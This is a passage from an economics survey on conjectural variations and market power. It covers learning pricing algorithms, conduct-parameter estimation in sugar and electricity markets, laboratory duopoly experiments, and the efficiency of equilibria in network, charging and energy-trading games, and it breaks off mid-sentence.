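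In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms: Stability, Exploration, and Supracompetitive Outcomes*, Lin and Sarıtaç (2025) study two firms that make the same estimation error. They derive a condition under which prices converge to the Nash equilibrium, and find that prices can end up higher if the firms' exploration is correlated or one firm updates its price faster than the other. In *Driven to Collusion*, Yang, Gao and Wang (2026) find that independent experiments alone lead to the Nash equilibrium, but that prices can rise towards the collusive level if sellers imitate each other's prices. Imitation makes prices move together, much as a shared repricing system does. In Brown and MacKay's model, by contrast, algorithms raise prices by reacting to rivals' prices, without any error in estimating demand.

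| Model | Where the price variation comes from | Where prices settle |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | Initial history and repricing | Many possible prices, depending on the history |
| Light and Wang | Experiments in the latest batch | Nash if independent, otherwise the equilibrium for A |
| Baek and colleagues | Independent exploration, then repricing | Above Nash if sellers start at similar prices |
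| Wu and Zeevi | Independent experiments and repricing | Nash if experiments stay the same size, many possible prices if they fade |
| Lin and Sarıtaç | Exploration and repricing | Nash if stable, possibly higher if exploration is correlated or update speeds differ |
| Yang and colleagues | Independent experiments, with or without imitation | Nash without imitation, possibly higher with it |

Whether high prices last also depends on whether sellers have a reason to change how they learn. A seller that experiments more than its rival estimates the slope more accurately, since the variance of its own price is the denominator of A_ij. Wu and Zeevi argue that each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more than the others, until all of them experiment permanently and prices reach the Nash level. But permanent experimentation lowers revenue. In the example, a seller that always varies its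 price by 0.2 in either direction loses about 0.08 of its 22.2 revenue per period.

A seller that includes its rivals' prices in its regression can avoid this cost, because it can gradually stop experimenting and still learn the true demand curve. Wu and Zeevi conclude that including them is better whatever the other sellers do. Light and Wang's seller 1 earned slightly more without seeing its rival's price, but its gain came from correlated experiments. Wu and Zeevi's sellers experiment independently, so leaving out rivals' prices creates no bias that they could profit from in the long run.

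## Evidence from market data and laboratory experiments

Sellers who omit their rivals' prices from their regressions can set prices as if they held a conjecture that none of them holds. A coefficient estimated from market data may therefore measure firms' beliefs about their rivals, summarize repeated play, or only describe how far the price exceeds marginal cost.

### Estimating conduct without cost data

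Hollway traces the use of conjectural variations in empirical studies of market power to a 1974 paper by Iwata. Many such studies have data only for a whole industry, and estimate the pricing equation

P + θQP′(Q) = MC

where θ is the conduct parameter. It is 0 for price takers and 1 for a cartel. If n identical firms all have the same r, θ equals (1 + r)/n, so it is 1/2 for two Cournot firms.

An economist who knows marginal cost can calculate θ directly, by multiplying the margin, as a share of the price, by the elasticity of demand. Usually, though, the economist has to infer both cost and conduct from the same prices and quantities. Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, showed when this is possible. Suppose inverse demand is a − bQ and marginal cost is c₀ + c₁Q. The pricing equation then becomes

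P = c₀ + (c₁ + θb)Q

If only a changes, the market moves along this line. The economist can measure the line's slope, c₁ + θb, but can't tell how much comes from rising costs and how much from market power.

The table compares two industries. One has the two Cournot firms from the sellers' example, with a constant unit cost of 10. The other has two price takers with a rising marginal cost of 10 + q.

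| Inverse demand | Cournot firms: output and price | Price takers: output and price |
|---|---|---|
| 100 − Q | 60 at 40 | 60 at 40 |
| 130 − Q | 80 at 50 | 80 at 50 |
| 70 − Q/2 | 80 at 30 | 60 at 40 |

The industries look identical in the first two rows, where only the intercept of demand differs. In the last row, buyers would still take 60 units at 40, but they are more sensitive to price. The price takers don't change their output because 40 still equals their marginal cost. The Cournot firms produce more because an extra unit now lowers the price by half as much.

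If the data match the Cournot column, the first two rows give c₀ = 10 and c₁ + θ = 1/2, and the last row gives c₁ + θ/2 = 1/4. Solving these gives θ = 1/2 and c₁ = 0, so the economist recovers both conduct and cost without cost data. Bresnahan suggests that the price of a substitute product could change the slope of demand in this way.

A change in slope is not always enough. Suppose the number of identical buyers doubles, so that demand goes from 100 − Q to 100 − Q/2. The Cournot firms keep charging 40, and so would price takers with a constant unit cost of 40. Matsumura and Otani (2026), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, prove that cost and conduct cannot be separated exactly when inverse demand has the form

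P = Q^α r(X) + s(Q)

for some α other than −1/θ. Here X stands for the observable factors that move demand, and r(X) is an ordinary function, unrelated to the conjecture r. If α is 0, X changes only the intercept, and if α is 1, it changes only the slope. The economist needs both to change, though two different factors can be responsible. The theorem corrects a 1982 result by Lawrence Lau that economists had long accepted as the general version of Bresnahan's argument. It assumes that the economist already knows the demand function and that no unobserved factors affect the market.

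### The sugar industry

To check estimates of this kind, economists need an industry whose costs they know. *Testing static oligopoly models* (Genesove and Mullin, 1998) uses cane sugar refining on the US East Coast from 1890 to 1914. Refiners needed 107.5 pounds of raw sugar to make 100 pounds of refined sugar, and trade journals reported the price of raw sugar. Testimony and government audits suggest that other inputs cost about 26 cents per 100 pounds of refined sugar.

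From these costs and an estimated demand curve, Genesove and Mullin calculated an average θ of about 0.10, the value for ten equal Cournot firms. On average, the industry had only six firms, and the largest had 63% of the market. Genesove and Mullin think the threat of new refineries or imports kept prices down.

They then estimated θ as if they didn't know the costs, using a seasonal change in demand. Canneries bought sugar in summer to preserve fruit, which raised demand and made it less sensitive to price. With linear demand and constant marginal cost, the pricing equation gives

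P = (θa + MC)/(1 + θ)

where a is the price at which buyers would stop buying. According to their demand estimates, a was $2.09 per hundred pounds higher in the canning season, so a monopolist would have raised its price by about $1.05. For a given price of raw sugar, refiners actually raised theirs by 8 cents. Setting 2.09θ/(1 + θ) equal to 0.08 gives a θ of about 0.04.

The full estimate of θ was 0.038, compared with 0.10 from known costs. Both values indicate little market power, but the estimate is less than half the direct measure and cannot rule out perfect competition. The method also put the cost of other inputs at 39 to 47 cents instead of 26. These errors arose because the method assumed that θ was the same in every season. Judging by the known costs, θ averaged 0.16 in the second quarter and 0.08 in the third, when canneries bought the most. The price therefore rose less in summer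 than it would have with a constant θ, which made the market look more competitive throughout the year.

The estimates were better at tracking changes, falling during price wars by about as much as the direct measure did. In one version, both measures implied that θ would fall by 0.18 if the largest refiner's share of capacity fell from 90% to 60%.

Genesove and Mullin also used a supply shock to test predictions. During the Cuban Revolution, the price of raw sugar rose by 68 cents in a year and that of refined sugar by 70 cents. A model of price takers predicted that the refined price would rise by 69 to 73 cents, and a monopoly model predicted 18 to 37. This is evidence that a low θ describes refiners' margins well. It doesn't show how refiners expected each other to respond, since a refiner that feared new entrants could have charged the same price as one that expected rivals to offset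 its output.

### Corts's criticism

Corts showed that the error in the sugar estimates could arise in any industry where θ varies with demand. In *Conduct parameters and the measurement of market power* (1999), he pointed out that the method infers the size of the margin from how the margin changes when demand does. Kim and Knittel (2004), in *Biases in Static Oligopoly Models*, set out the argument formally. If demand is linear with slope −b, the true value is

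θ = (P − MC)/(bQ)

but when demand shifts, the method estimates

θ̂ = (change in P − MC)/(b × change in Q)

The two are equal if the margin is always proportional to output, as it is when firms have a constant r. The margin need not be proportional to output when firms collude under the threat of punishment.

Suppose the two firms in the sellers' example collude, and a firm that cheats would lose future profits worth 81 today. The firms restrict output as much as they can without making cheating worthwhile. In the second row, demand is temporarily higher, so cheating is more tempting but the punishment is the same.

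| Inverse demand | Output per firm | Price | Margin | True θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − Q | 24 | 52 | 42 | 0.88 |
| 106 − Q | 26 | 54 | 44 | 0.85 |

The firms' conduct is close to the cartel value of 1. But the margin rises by only 2 while total output rises by 4, so θ̂ is 1/2 and the firms appear to be Cournot competitors. The method also estimates their unit cost as 28 instead of 10. In this example, θ̂ is 1/2 for any threatened loss too small to sustain the full cartel output. If the threatened loss is large enough to sustain the cartel output at every level of demand, θ̂ is correctly 1.

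The example also shows how the three possible meanings of a coefficient differ. The true θ of 0.88 describes the margin and summarizes the effect of the threat, but the estimate of 1/2 doesn't do either. Neither number represents a belief about an immediate response, because the punishment comes later.

Genesove and Mullin accept that θ varied with demand in the sugar industry, but argue that a method should be judged by its results rather than its assumptions. The sugar results are only a limited defence because, as they acknowledge, Corts expected the method to perform badly only when θ is large. Kim and Knittel report that when Clay and Troesken repeated the test in 2003 for the American whiskey industry, the method overstated margins instead of understating them. Economists therefore can't correct the bias by assuming that the true value is always higher.

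### Removing the bias and comparing models

Data on individual firms can remove the bias in some cases. Puller (2009), in *Estimation of competitive conduct when firms are efficiently colluding*, shows that when N firms collude as far as the threat of punishment allows, each firm's margin is Nbq minus an amount that keeps cheating unattractive. In the example, the margin is 2q − 6 before demand rises and 2q − 8 afterwards. The amount subtracted is the same for every firm in a given period, so a regression can account for it with a separate constant for each period. The coefficient on bq is then 2 for this cartel, whereas it would be 1 for Cournot firms and 0 for price takers.

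The regression works only if firms sell different amounts, because otherwise the constants would absorb all the variation. But Puller derives the formula for identical firms and notes that cost differences complicate how a cartel divides its output. Puller also warns that the method may fail if firms collude less effectively than the threat would allow.

Much recent work compares specific models of conduct instead of estimating a θ that could lie anywhere between them. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) describes the existing procedure, in which the economist works out the marginal costs that each of two models implies and then tests statistically which model fits better.

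Suppose, for example, that an economist is comparing Cournot competition with price taking, and the data again match the Cournot column. If the firms were price takers, their marginal cost at 80 units would be 50 in the second row and 30 in the third, even though only demand had changed. The Cournot model fits better because it implies a cost of 10 in every row. Without the third row, a rising marginal cost curve could explain the costs implied by price taking in both remaining rows. Matsumura and Otani conclude that these tests need the same kinds of demand changes as estimates of θ do.

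An economist who tests two models against each other can still choose the worse one if neither is right. For the colluding firms in the previous example, the Cournot model implies a unit cost of 28 at both levels of demand, while the cartel model implies 4 at the first and 2 at the second. An economist who expects unit cost to be constant would choose Cournot, although the firms' prices are much closer to those the cartel model predicts.

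### Conjectured price responses in electricity markets

Economists can simulate electricity prices under different assumptions about competition by giving each generator a conjectured price slope, like the influence coefficient v in Kalashnikov and colleagues' model. Each generator produces until P − vq equals its marginal cost, where P is the price and q is its output, so an economist who knows that cost can fit v to past prices and output. If a generator sells 500 megawatt-hours at $40 each and has a marginal cost of $30, its fitted v is 10/500, or $0.02.

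Bids provide another way to find the slope. Suppose demand is fixed and, according to their bids, rivals would supply 40 megawatt-hours less if the price fell by $1. An extra megawatt-hour from this generator would then lower the price by 1/40 of a dollar, or $0.025. The generator could know this slope exactly and still have a fitted v of $0.02 if it had already sold 100 of its 500 megawatt-hours at a fixed price. Only the other 400 would lose value when the market price fell, so its best margin would be 400 × 0.025 = $10, which is the margin it charges. An analyst who overlooked the fixed-price sales could wrongly conclude from the fitted v that the generator underestimates its price impact.

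As with r, an economist can test a fitted v only under new conditions, where it may no longer hold. If the generator's contracts expired, for example, its best margin would change even if its beliefs and its rivals' bids stayed the same.

Kim and Knittel compared estimates with known costs in California's wholesale electricity market, which opened in 1998. Retail customers paid fixed prices, so total demand didn't respond to the wholesale price in the short run. The large fossil-fuel generators still faced a sloping demand curve, because other suppliers sold more when the price rose. Kim and Knittel estimated this response using three mathematical forms.

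With known costs, θ was about 0.07 under all three forms, roughly the value for 14 equal Cournot firms, although only about five large generators competed. Without cost data, the estimate was 0.063 under a linear form but 0.226 and 0.162 under the two forms that used logarithms. An economist without cost data could not have known which estimate to trust.

The estimates also tracked changes in conduct poorly. They rose sharply in 2000 and were highest at weekends, whereas the measure based on known costs varied little from year to year and was highest at peak hours on weekdays. The cost-based measure is itself imperfect. In 45% of hours the measured marginal cost was above the price, probably because shutting down and restarting a plant is expensive, and Kim and Knittel used the price as the cost in those hours. They treat θ purely as a description of margins and don't try to find out what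 generators believed.

A single θ for a whole market can also hide differences between firms. Orea and Steinbuks (2011) therefore treat conduct in the California market as partly random, which lets them estimate a separate, time-varying θ for each firm.

British data offer an indirect test of consistent conjectures. Menezes and Quiggin argue that simulations of the British electricity market published by Green and Newbery in 1992 can be read as predictions of the consistent-conjectures model. Wolfram found in 1999 that actual markups were lower than in the simulations, which Menezes and Quiggin interpret as a rejection of consistent conjectures. Wolfram suggested that generators may have kept prices low to discourage new competitors. The consistent-conjectures model leaves out this motive, so the low markups don't show whether generators were right about their existing rivals' responses.

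### Holt's laboratory test

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets costs and demand and can change the rules to see what happens. Holt designed an experiment in which consistent conjectures and Cournot's model make very different predictions. Pairs of students chose whole-number outputs from 4 to 22 at the same time. A student who chose x when the pair's total was X earned

x(12 − X/2) + 45 cents

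| Prediction | Output per student | Total output | Earnings per student, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 6 | 12 | 81 |
| Cournot | 8 | 16 | 77 |
| Consistent conjectures | 12 | 24 | 45 |

The extra 45 cents let students earn something at the consistent outcome, where profit would otherwise be zero. In an earlier experiment by Fouraker and Siegel, output limits in two-seller markets let subjects guarantee themselves a profit by producing less, which gave them a reason to avoid the consistent outcome. Holt allowed outputs high enough that no choice could guarantee more than 45 cents.

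Each of the 24 students had a table showing the earnings from every pair of outputs, and couldn't communicate with the student in the other room. After each period from the seventh on, a die roll ended the market with a probability of one sixth. The 12 pairs played for 13 periods, and then 16 of the students played nine more with new partners.

Total output in the final period had a mean and median between 14 and 16, and never exceeded 21. Only one pair was often closer to the consistent-conjectures prediction of 24 than to the Cournot prediction of 16. Several pairs colluded at 6 units each.

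In this market, students with conjecture r would each produce 24/(3 + r) units. A combined output of 14 therefore corresponds to an r of about 0.43, and a combined output of 16 to an r of 0. The positive value does not necessarily mean that students expected an immediate response. High outputs were usually attempts to punish a partner for not cutting back. One student raised output from 6 to 19 for one period, then returned to 6.

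Holt also ran a version without repeated play, in which 12 other students faced a new partner in each of ten periods. No pair colluded successfully in the later periods, and 7 of the 12 students chose the Cournot output of 8 in the last one. This supports reading a positive r as a summary of repeated play, since these students couldn't reward or punish the same partner in a later period. The comparison is imperfect because they had already taken part in other duopoly experiments.

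In the earlier single-period version, two thirds of the students chose 9. One student wrote that producing 9 instead of 8 cost only a cent and kept the other firm's profits down. An economist who saw only the choices would calculate an r of −1/3 and might mistake this rivalry for a belief that partners would cut output in response to an increase.

The older experiments that Holt reviews are less clear-cut. In Fouraker and Siegel's three-seller markets, median total output was 58, close to the consistent prediction of 60 and well above the Nash predictions of 45 and 48. In price-setting experiments by Dolbear, Lave and colleagues, the average price was 19.5, close to the consistent prediction of 19.2. But that average also lies between the Nash prices of 17 and 18 and the collusive price of 23, so partial collusion explains it just as well. Holt's experiment therefore rules out consistent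 conjectures as a general description of behaviour, but not in every market.

Holt recorded students' choices and their reasons, but didn't ask them to forecast their partner's output. A single forecast would not have been enough to measure r, the slope a student believed in. An experimenter would need to ask what the partner would produce if the student chose 8, and again if the student chose 9.

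## When the equilibrium matches the social optimum

A trader's belief about the price slope affects other people too, because it determines how much the trader buys or sells. Whether the market trades too little or too much depends on how the price compares with the cost of supplying one more unit.

### The matching condition

Suppose buyer i purchases x_i units at a price p and expects each further unit to raise the price by β_i. It buys until

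marginal value = p + β_i x_i

where β_i x_i is the extra amount it expects to pay on the units it already buys. Payments cancel out of total surplus, so a planner who wants to maximize it supplies buyer i until

marginal value = marginal social cost

which is the cost of one more unit to everyone it affects. If every buyer predicts the price correctly, the two conditions lead to the same purchases when

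β_i x_i = marginal social cost − p

The price impact a buyer expects must therefore make up exactly for any cost that the price leaves out.

### When the price equals marginal social cost

In the buyers' example, the price equals total purchases X. If the suppliers' marginal cost is also X, supplying X units costs X²/2. The price then equals the full cost of supplying another unit, so the optimum requires β = 0. Price takers buy 4 units each, and total surplus for buyers and suppliers together is 48.

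In the Nash equilibrium, buyers know their true price impact of 1 and each buys 3 units. The buyers together gain 11, but the suppliers lose 14, so total surplus falls to 45. At β = 2, total surplus is 40.3.

Competitive equilibria are Pareto efficient, a result economists call the first welfare theorem. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss*, apply it to users who share a communication link and pay its marginal cost per unit of data. If the users are price takers, their choices maximize total surplus.

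The theorem requires traders to act as if they had no price impact, whether or not they have any. In the buyers' example, both buyers do affect the price, and the market is efficient only because they believe they don't.

### When the price equals average cost

On a congested road or a shared computer, the "price" may be a delay that every user suffers. Suppose each unit of use costs its user X, so that total cost is X². The price X is now the average cost. One more unit costs its own user X and also makes the other X units dearer, so marginal social cost is

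p + p′(X)X = 2X

where p′(X) is the slope of the price. Equilibrium and optimum now match only if

β_i = p′(X)X/x_i

With two identical buyers, this slope is 2. The table compares the two markets and includes the consistent conjecture of r = −0.38, which is a slope of 0.62.

| β | Units per buyer | Total surplus if price equals marginal cost | Total surplus if price equals average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
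| 0 | 4 | 48 | 16 |
| 0.62 | 3.32 | 46.6 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 45 | 27 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 28.8 |

Each buyer purchases the same amount in both markets because its own bill is the same. But of the four beliefs, the one that is best in one market is worst in the other. Even buyers who correctly believe their impact is 1 overuse a congested resource, because they count the delay to their own units but not to the other buyer's units.

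The last column is also the buyers' combined surplus in the first market, where suppliers keep the difference between the price and their costs. An economist who counted only buyers' surplus would therefore prefer β = 2 to β = 0. When the price equals average cost, suppliers make no profit, so the buyers' surplus is the total surplus.

If the buyers differ, they need different slopes. Suppose the first unit is worth 13.2 to one buyer and 10.8 to the other, and these values fall by 1 with each unit as before. On the congested resource, the optimum gives the first buyer 3.6 units and the second 1.2, which requires slopes of 1.33 and 4. A unit causes the same delay whoever uses it, so both buyers must stop where the value of another unit exceeds the price by the same amount. That gap equals the slope times the quantity bought, so the smaller user must expect the larger price impact per unit.

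A similar condition applies to sellers. The equilibrium is efficient when the price exceeds their marginal cost by the social cost they don't bear. In the sellers' example there is no such cost, so price taking is efficient. But suppose each unit causes pollution that costs other people 30. Marginal social cost is then 40, which equals the Cournot price, so the Cournot outcome is efficient. After subtracting the cost of pollution, total surplus is 1,800 at the Cournot outcome, 1,350 at the competitive one and 1,687.5 under the cartel.

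### What happens as traders become small

Suppose supply grows with the number of buyers n, so that the price is 2X/n. The original example is the case n = 2. A price taker still buys 4 units, while a buyer who knows its true impact of 2/n buys 12/(3 + 2/n).

| Number of buyers | Units per buyer | Share of maximum surplus, price equals marginal cost | Share of maximum surplus, price equals average cost |
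|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 84% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 3.75 | 99.6% | 68% |
| 100 | 3.97 | 99.996% | 57% |

When the price equals marginal cost, doubling the number of buyers cuts the lost surplus to about a quarter. Each buyer's price impact roughly halves, which halves both the gap between what the last unit is worth and what it costs, and the shortfall in purchases. The lost surplus is about half the product of that gap and the shortfall.

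When the price equals average cost, adding users moves the equilibrium further from the social optimum. A single user bears all the congestion it causes and so chooses the optimum, but each of 100 users bears only a hundredth of the congestion from an extra unit. To reach the optimum, each would still have to believe that an extra unit raises the price by 2, when it actually raises it by only 0.02.

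Having many traders does not guarantee the social optimum if one of them remains large. Suppose one buyer values every unit at 12, and the price again equals both total purchases and marginal cost. If this buyer is alone and strategic, it buys 6 units and total surplus is 54, compared with a maximum of 72. If many tiny buyers who value a unit at just over 8 join the market, the large buyer cuts its purchases to 4 units, the tiny buyers buy another 4, and total surplus falls to 48. The market is less efficient with more buyers because some units go to buyers who value them less.

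### Bounds on the loss

The last example is the worst case in Johari and Tsitsiklis's main theorem, which guarantees at least two thirds of the maximum surplus at any Nash equilibrium. The theorem assumes that:

- each user's utility is smooth, never falls with use, is not negative at zero use, and rises more slowly as use increases (or at a constant rate)
- users choose quantities, and all pay the same price, equal to marginal cost
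- marginal cost is a rising straight line

The same bound holds in a network of such links, where users choose how much to send along each path and pay the sum of its links' prices. The guarantee holds even if the network operator doesn't know the users' utilities.

The bound applies only when users correctly predict how their own quantity affects the price while other quantities stay fixed. If they assume the wrong slopes, the loss of surplus can be larger. In the buyers' example, if both buyers have a β of 9, each buys one unit and total surplus is 21 out of a possible 48, a loss of 56%.

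The straight-line assumption also matters because, as Johari and Tsitsiklis note, the loss can be arbitrarily large without it. For example, suppose the price is X¹⁰⁰, which stays near zero until purchases approach one unit and then rises very steeply. One buyer values each unit at 1, and a crowd of tiny buyers values each at just over 0.1. If all buyers are price takers, the first buyer buys the whole unit, and total surplus is 0.99. If the first buyer is strategic, it buys only 0.09 units because it expects buying more to raise the price steeply. The crowd buys nearly all the rest, and total surplus falls to about 0.18.

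A different way of placing orders limits this damage. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004), two or more users share a link of fixed capacity. Each names a total payment instead of a quantity, and receives a share of the capacity equal to its share of all payments. A strategic user's best payment satisfies

marginal value × (1 − its share of the capacity) = price

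A user with 1% of the link therefore behaves almost like a price taker, while a user with half the link stops buying when another unit is still worth twice its price.

Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that total utility is at least three quarters of the maximum, provided each user's utility is smooth, strictly increasing, concave and not negative at zero use. About a quarter is lost if, for example, a link has a capacity of 10, one user values each unit at 10 and a crowd of tiny users values each unit at just over 5. The large user gets only half the link, so total utility is about 75, compared with 100 if the large user had all of it.

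Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*, extend this payment system to links whose total supply rises with the price. The loss is then at most about 34% of the maximum surplus for any convex marginal cost that starts at zero, however steep. But users must make a separate payment to each link, because the loss can again be arbitrarily large if a user makes one payment for a whole path. Separate payments are unnecessary if users choose quantities instead, but the guarantee then holds only when marginal cost is a straight line.

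### Charging electric cars

Owners of electric cars often need a fixed amount of electricity by morning and choose only when to charge. This changes the condition for the equilibrium to match the social optimum, because only the differences between hours matter. Price takers move their charging to cheaper hours until no move would save money. A planner minimizing the total electricity bill does the same using marginal social cost, which is p + p′(X)X in each hour, instead of price.

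These two rules can agree even though the price leaves out part of the cost. If the price is αXᵏ in every hour, for some positive α and k, then marginal social cost is (k + 1) times the price. Hours with equal prices also have equal marginal social costs, so price takers minimize the bill.

Strategic drivers may not reach the social optimum. Suppose the price in each of two hours equals that hour's total demand. Other households use 6 units in the first hour and none in the second, whatever the price. A price-taking driver who needs 10 units charges 2 in the first hour and 8 in the second, which makes both prices 8 and minimizes the total bill.

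| Driver's behaviour | Driver's bill | Other households' bill | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-taking | 80 | 48 | 128 |
| Strategic | 75.5 | 57 | 132.5 |

The strategic driver moves 1.5 units to the first hour, which lowers the price of the larger purchase in the second. The driver gains 4.5 and the other households lose 9. If ten strategic drivers each need one unit instead, the total bill is only 128.15.

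Researchers have proved that the loss disappears in much more general charging games. Ma, Callaway and Hiskens (2013) showed this for large fleets of identical cars. Deori, Margellos and Prandini (2016), in *Price of anarchy in electric vehicle charging control games*, allowed cars to differ in how much energy they need and when they can charge. When the price is proportional to total demand, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and its cost approaches the social optimum as the number of cars grows. The equilibrium minimizes the total bill plus an extra term for each car's effect on its own bill. With m similar cars, the total bill grows in proportion to m², but the sum of the extra terms grows only in proportion to m, so the extra terms become negligible relative to the bill as m increases.

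Paccagnan, Parise and Lygeros (2018), in *On the Efficiency of Nash Equilibria in Aggregative Charging Games*, extended the result to any price of the form αXᵏ. They proved that with M cars the excess cost per car is at most a constant divided by √M. For any other price formula that depends only on demand in the same hour, they showed how to construct growing fleets whose equilibrium cost stays above the optimum, even if all the cars are identical.

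One of their simulations shows how large this gap can be. Electricity costs 0.15 per unit in nine evening hours and 0.15y in nine later hours, where y is average charging per car in that hour. Each car needs 9 units. Price takers charge one unit in each of the later hours, at a price of 0.15, so each pays 1.35. At the social optimum, the cars do half their charging in the evening and each pays about 1.01. The price of anarchy for price takers is therefore 4/3. An extra unit raises everyone else's bill in the later hours but not in the evening, and the price doesn't reflect this difference.

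It helps here if drivers know their own price impact. With two strategic drivers, the total bill is only 4% above the optimum, because each shifts a third of their charging to the evening. With ten it is 22% above, and in the simulation by Paccagnan and colleagues the excess approaches 33% as the fleet grows. Adding other electricity demand reduced the excess, while varying how much charge each car needed made little difference. Roughgarden and Tardos had earlier found the same limit, 4/3 of the optimum, for drivers choosing between roads when delays increase linearly with traffic.

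In all of these charging results, the social optimum is the lowest total bill. This measure leaves out generators' profits, so a lower bill may partly be a transfer from generators to consumers.

### Shifting demand between locations

*Strategic Spatial Load Shifting and Market Efficiency* (Brenner, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies a large electricity user, such as a data-centre company, that can move its computing between locations. Its total demand is fixed, as in the charging games, but the price at each location equals the marginal cost of supplying electricity there. These prices can differ because power lines have limited capacity.

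If the company can move only a little demand, the same generators and power lines set prices before and after the move. Prices then stay constant, so the company's true price impact is zero. Brenner and colleagues prove that the company's cheapest choice then also minimizes the cost of running the system. The conflict arises when the company can move enough demand to change which generator or power line sets a price.

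Their example has three zones. The company can move up to half of its demand, and costs are in dollars per megawatt-hour.

| Outcome | Company's cost | System cost |
|---|---|---|
| No shifting | 17.60 | 47.20 |
| Lowest system cost | 15.32 | 44.90 |
| Lowest company cost | 15.25 | 48.83 |

To minimize system cost, the company would move demand into the zone with the cheapest generation. Moving demand out of that zone saves the company 7 cents more, because the price there drops from $40 to zero, which lowers its bill for most of its remaining demand. But this raises system cost by $3.93, because expensive generators elsewhere must produce more.

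Such outcomes were less common on a larger test system with 73 grid locations. Brenner and colleagues simulated a year in which four flexible sites used about 20% of all electricity. Compared with no shifting, the company's choices raised system cost in 4.6% of hours when it could move up to a quarter of its demand, and in 10.7% when it could move half. The table shows the annual changes when it could move half, in millions of dollars.

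| Change from no shifting | Company minimizes its own bill | Planner minimizes system cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible company's bill | −30.6 | −23.1 |
| Other consumers' bills | −23.0 | −3.4 |
| Generators' profits | −20.1 | +5.6 |
| System operating cost | −4.2 | −4.7 |

Compared with the planner's outcome, strategic shifting saves the company another 7.5 million and other consumers another 19.6 million, while generators lose 25.7 million. System cost is only 0.5 million higher. Strategic shifting therefore mainly moves money from generators to consumers, although other consumers could lose in particular hours.

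The simulations include no run with a price-taking company, but such a run would produce the same system cost as the planner's column. Every price equals marginal system cost, so the first welfare theorem applies, and a price-taking company would be willing to make the planner's shift at the prices that result from it.

### Households that sell stored electricity

Eschenbaum and Greber (2026) compare the two kinds of behaviour directly in *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading*. In their simulations, participants with solar panels or batteries trade with their neighbours on a platform, which buys any missing electricity from the grid and sells any surplus to it. Payments within the community cancel out, so the social cost is what the community pays the grid.

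Neural networks controlled the batteries. In the strategic version, training took into account how each battery's sales changed the platform's prices. In the price-taking version, it treated those prices as given. With three batteries of different sizes and three participants without any, the daily grid cost was:

- $5.67 with a planner
- $5.71 with price takers
- $6.07 with strategic battery owners, 6.3% more than with price takers

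The platform's prices don't equal the marginal cost of grid electricity, so price takers fall slightly short of the optimum. Strategic owners sell less stored electricity in the evening, which raises the average evening price for buyers from 13 to 16 cents per kilowatt-hour. The extra cost was 9.3% rather than 6.3% in a separate set of training runs, so its exact size is uncertain.

The gap shrinks when more people own the batteries. In another simulation, Eschenbaum and Greber divided a fixed battery capacity among one, two or three owners.

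| Battery owners | Daily grid cost, price-taking | Daily grid cost, strategic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.02 | $2.77 | 37% |
| 2 | $2.10 | $2.45 | 17% |
| 3 | $2.28 | $2.30 | 0.9% |

A single strategic owner gains 8 cents a day, while the two participants without batteries lose 36 and 46 cents. Competition reduces this harm, but by less than the last column suggests, because about a third of the narrowing comes from the rising cost under price taking. That rise probably reflects how well the networks learned, since price takers with the same total capacity should do equally well however many owners there are.

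The platform's pricing rule also matters. Eschenbaum and Greber tried three rules in the community with six participants. One sets prices by the ratio of supply to demand, and another lowers the price linearly as surplus supply grows. The third, a mid-market rule, starts from the midpoint between the grid's buying and selling prices and adjusts it only for the side with excess volume. The table shows how each daily cost changes when battery owners act strategically instead of taking prices as given.

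| Pricing rule | Three battery owners together | Three other participants together | Grid cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-demand ratio | −$0.06 | +$0.39 | +$0.49 |
| Straight line | −$0.08 | +$0.08 | +$0.04 |
| Mid-market | −$0.01 | +$0.01 | −$0.01 |

Under the supply-demand ratio, most of the other participants' losses are wasted on extra grid electricity. Under the straight-line rule, battery owners gain about as much as the others lose. Strategic behaviour gains almost nothing under the mid-market rule because sales rarely move the price, but the rule also removes the reward for storing electricity just to resell it.

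Even with strategic owners, participants without batteries are better off than they would be without the platform. A household with neither panels nor a battery would pay $1,585 a year if it bought only from the grid, $921 on a platform with price takers, and $971 on one with strategic owners.

Eschenbaum and Greber also tested letting battery owners see past prices. This lowered the daily grid cost from $5.69 to $5.64 when the owners were price takers, but raised it from $6.22 to $6.75 when they were strategic. The strategic results varied widely between training runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Its direction fits the buyers' example, where total surplus falls if buyers learn their true price impact when the price already equals marginal cost.

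## Choosing agents' beliefs to reach an efficient outcome

Traders' beliefs about their own impact affect how efficient a market is, so a designer might try to choose those beliefs. Morri and colleagues point out in *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games*, citing Figuières and colleagues, that any outcome of a game is an equilibrium under some set of conjectures. This includes outcomes that are better for the players than the Nash equilibrium but that they would otherwise abandon.

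### Users of a shared link

Su and van der Schaar study devices that share a communication link of capacity C. In a simple version of their model, user i sends data at a rate x_i, total use is X, and the user's utility is

x_i^(k_i) × (C − X)

Spare capacity, C − X, matters because data wait longer when little of it is left. The exponent k_i measures how much the user values sending more data compared with sending it quickly. At the Nash equilibrium,

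x_i = k_i C/(1 + Σ_j k_j)

To find the Pareto-efficient points, Su and van der Schaar give each user a weight ω_i, with the weights adding up to 1, and maximize the weighted sum of the logarithms of the utilities. The result is

x_i = ω_i k_i C/(1 + Σ_j ω_j k_j)

Total use is lower here than at the Nash equilibrium, which is therefore never efficient with two or more users.

Suppose two users each have a utility of x(12 − X), where x is the user's own use and X is the two users' total use. At the Nash equilibrium, each uses 4 units and has a utility of 16. If each used only 3, spare capacity (12 − X) would rise from 4 to 6, and each user's utility would rise to 18.

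The users can't see each other's rates, but they can observe spare capacity. Each believes that it will lose β units of spare capacity for every unit it adds. In each round, a user picks its best rate under this belief, observes the resulting spare capacity and uses the new observation as its starting point. It never revises β. The rates come to rest at

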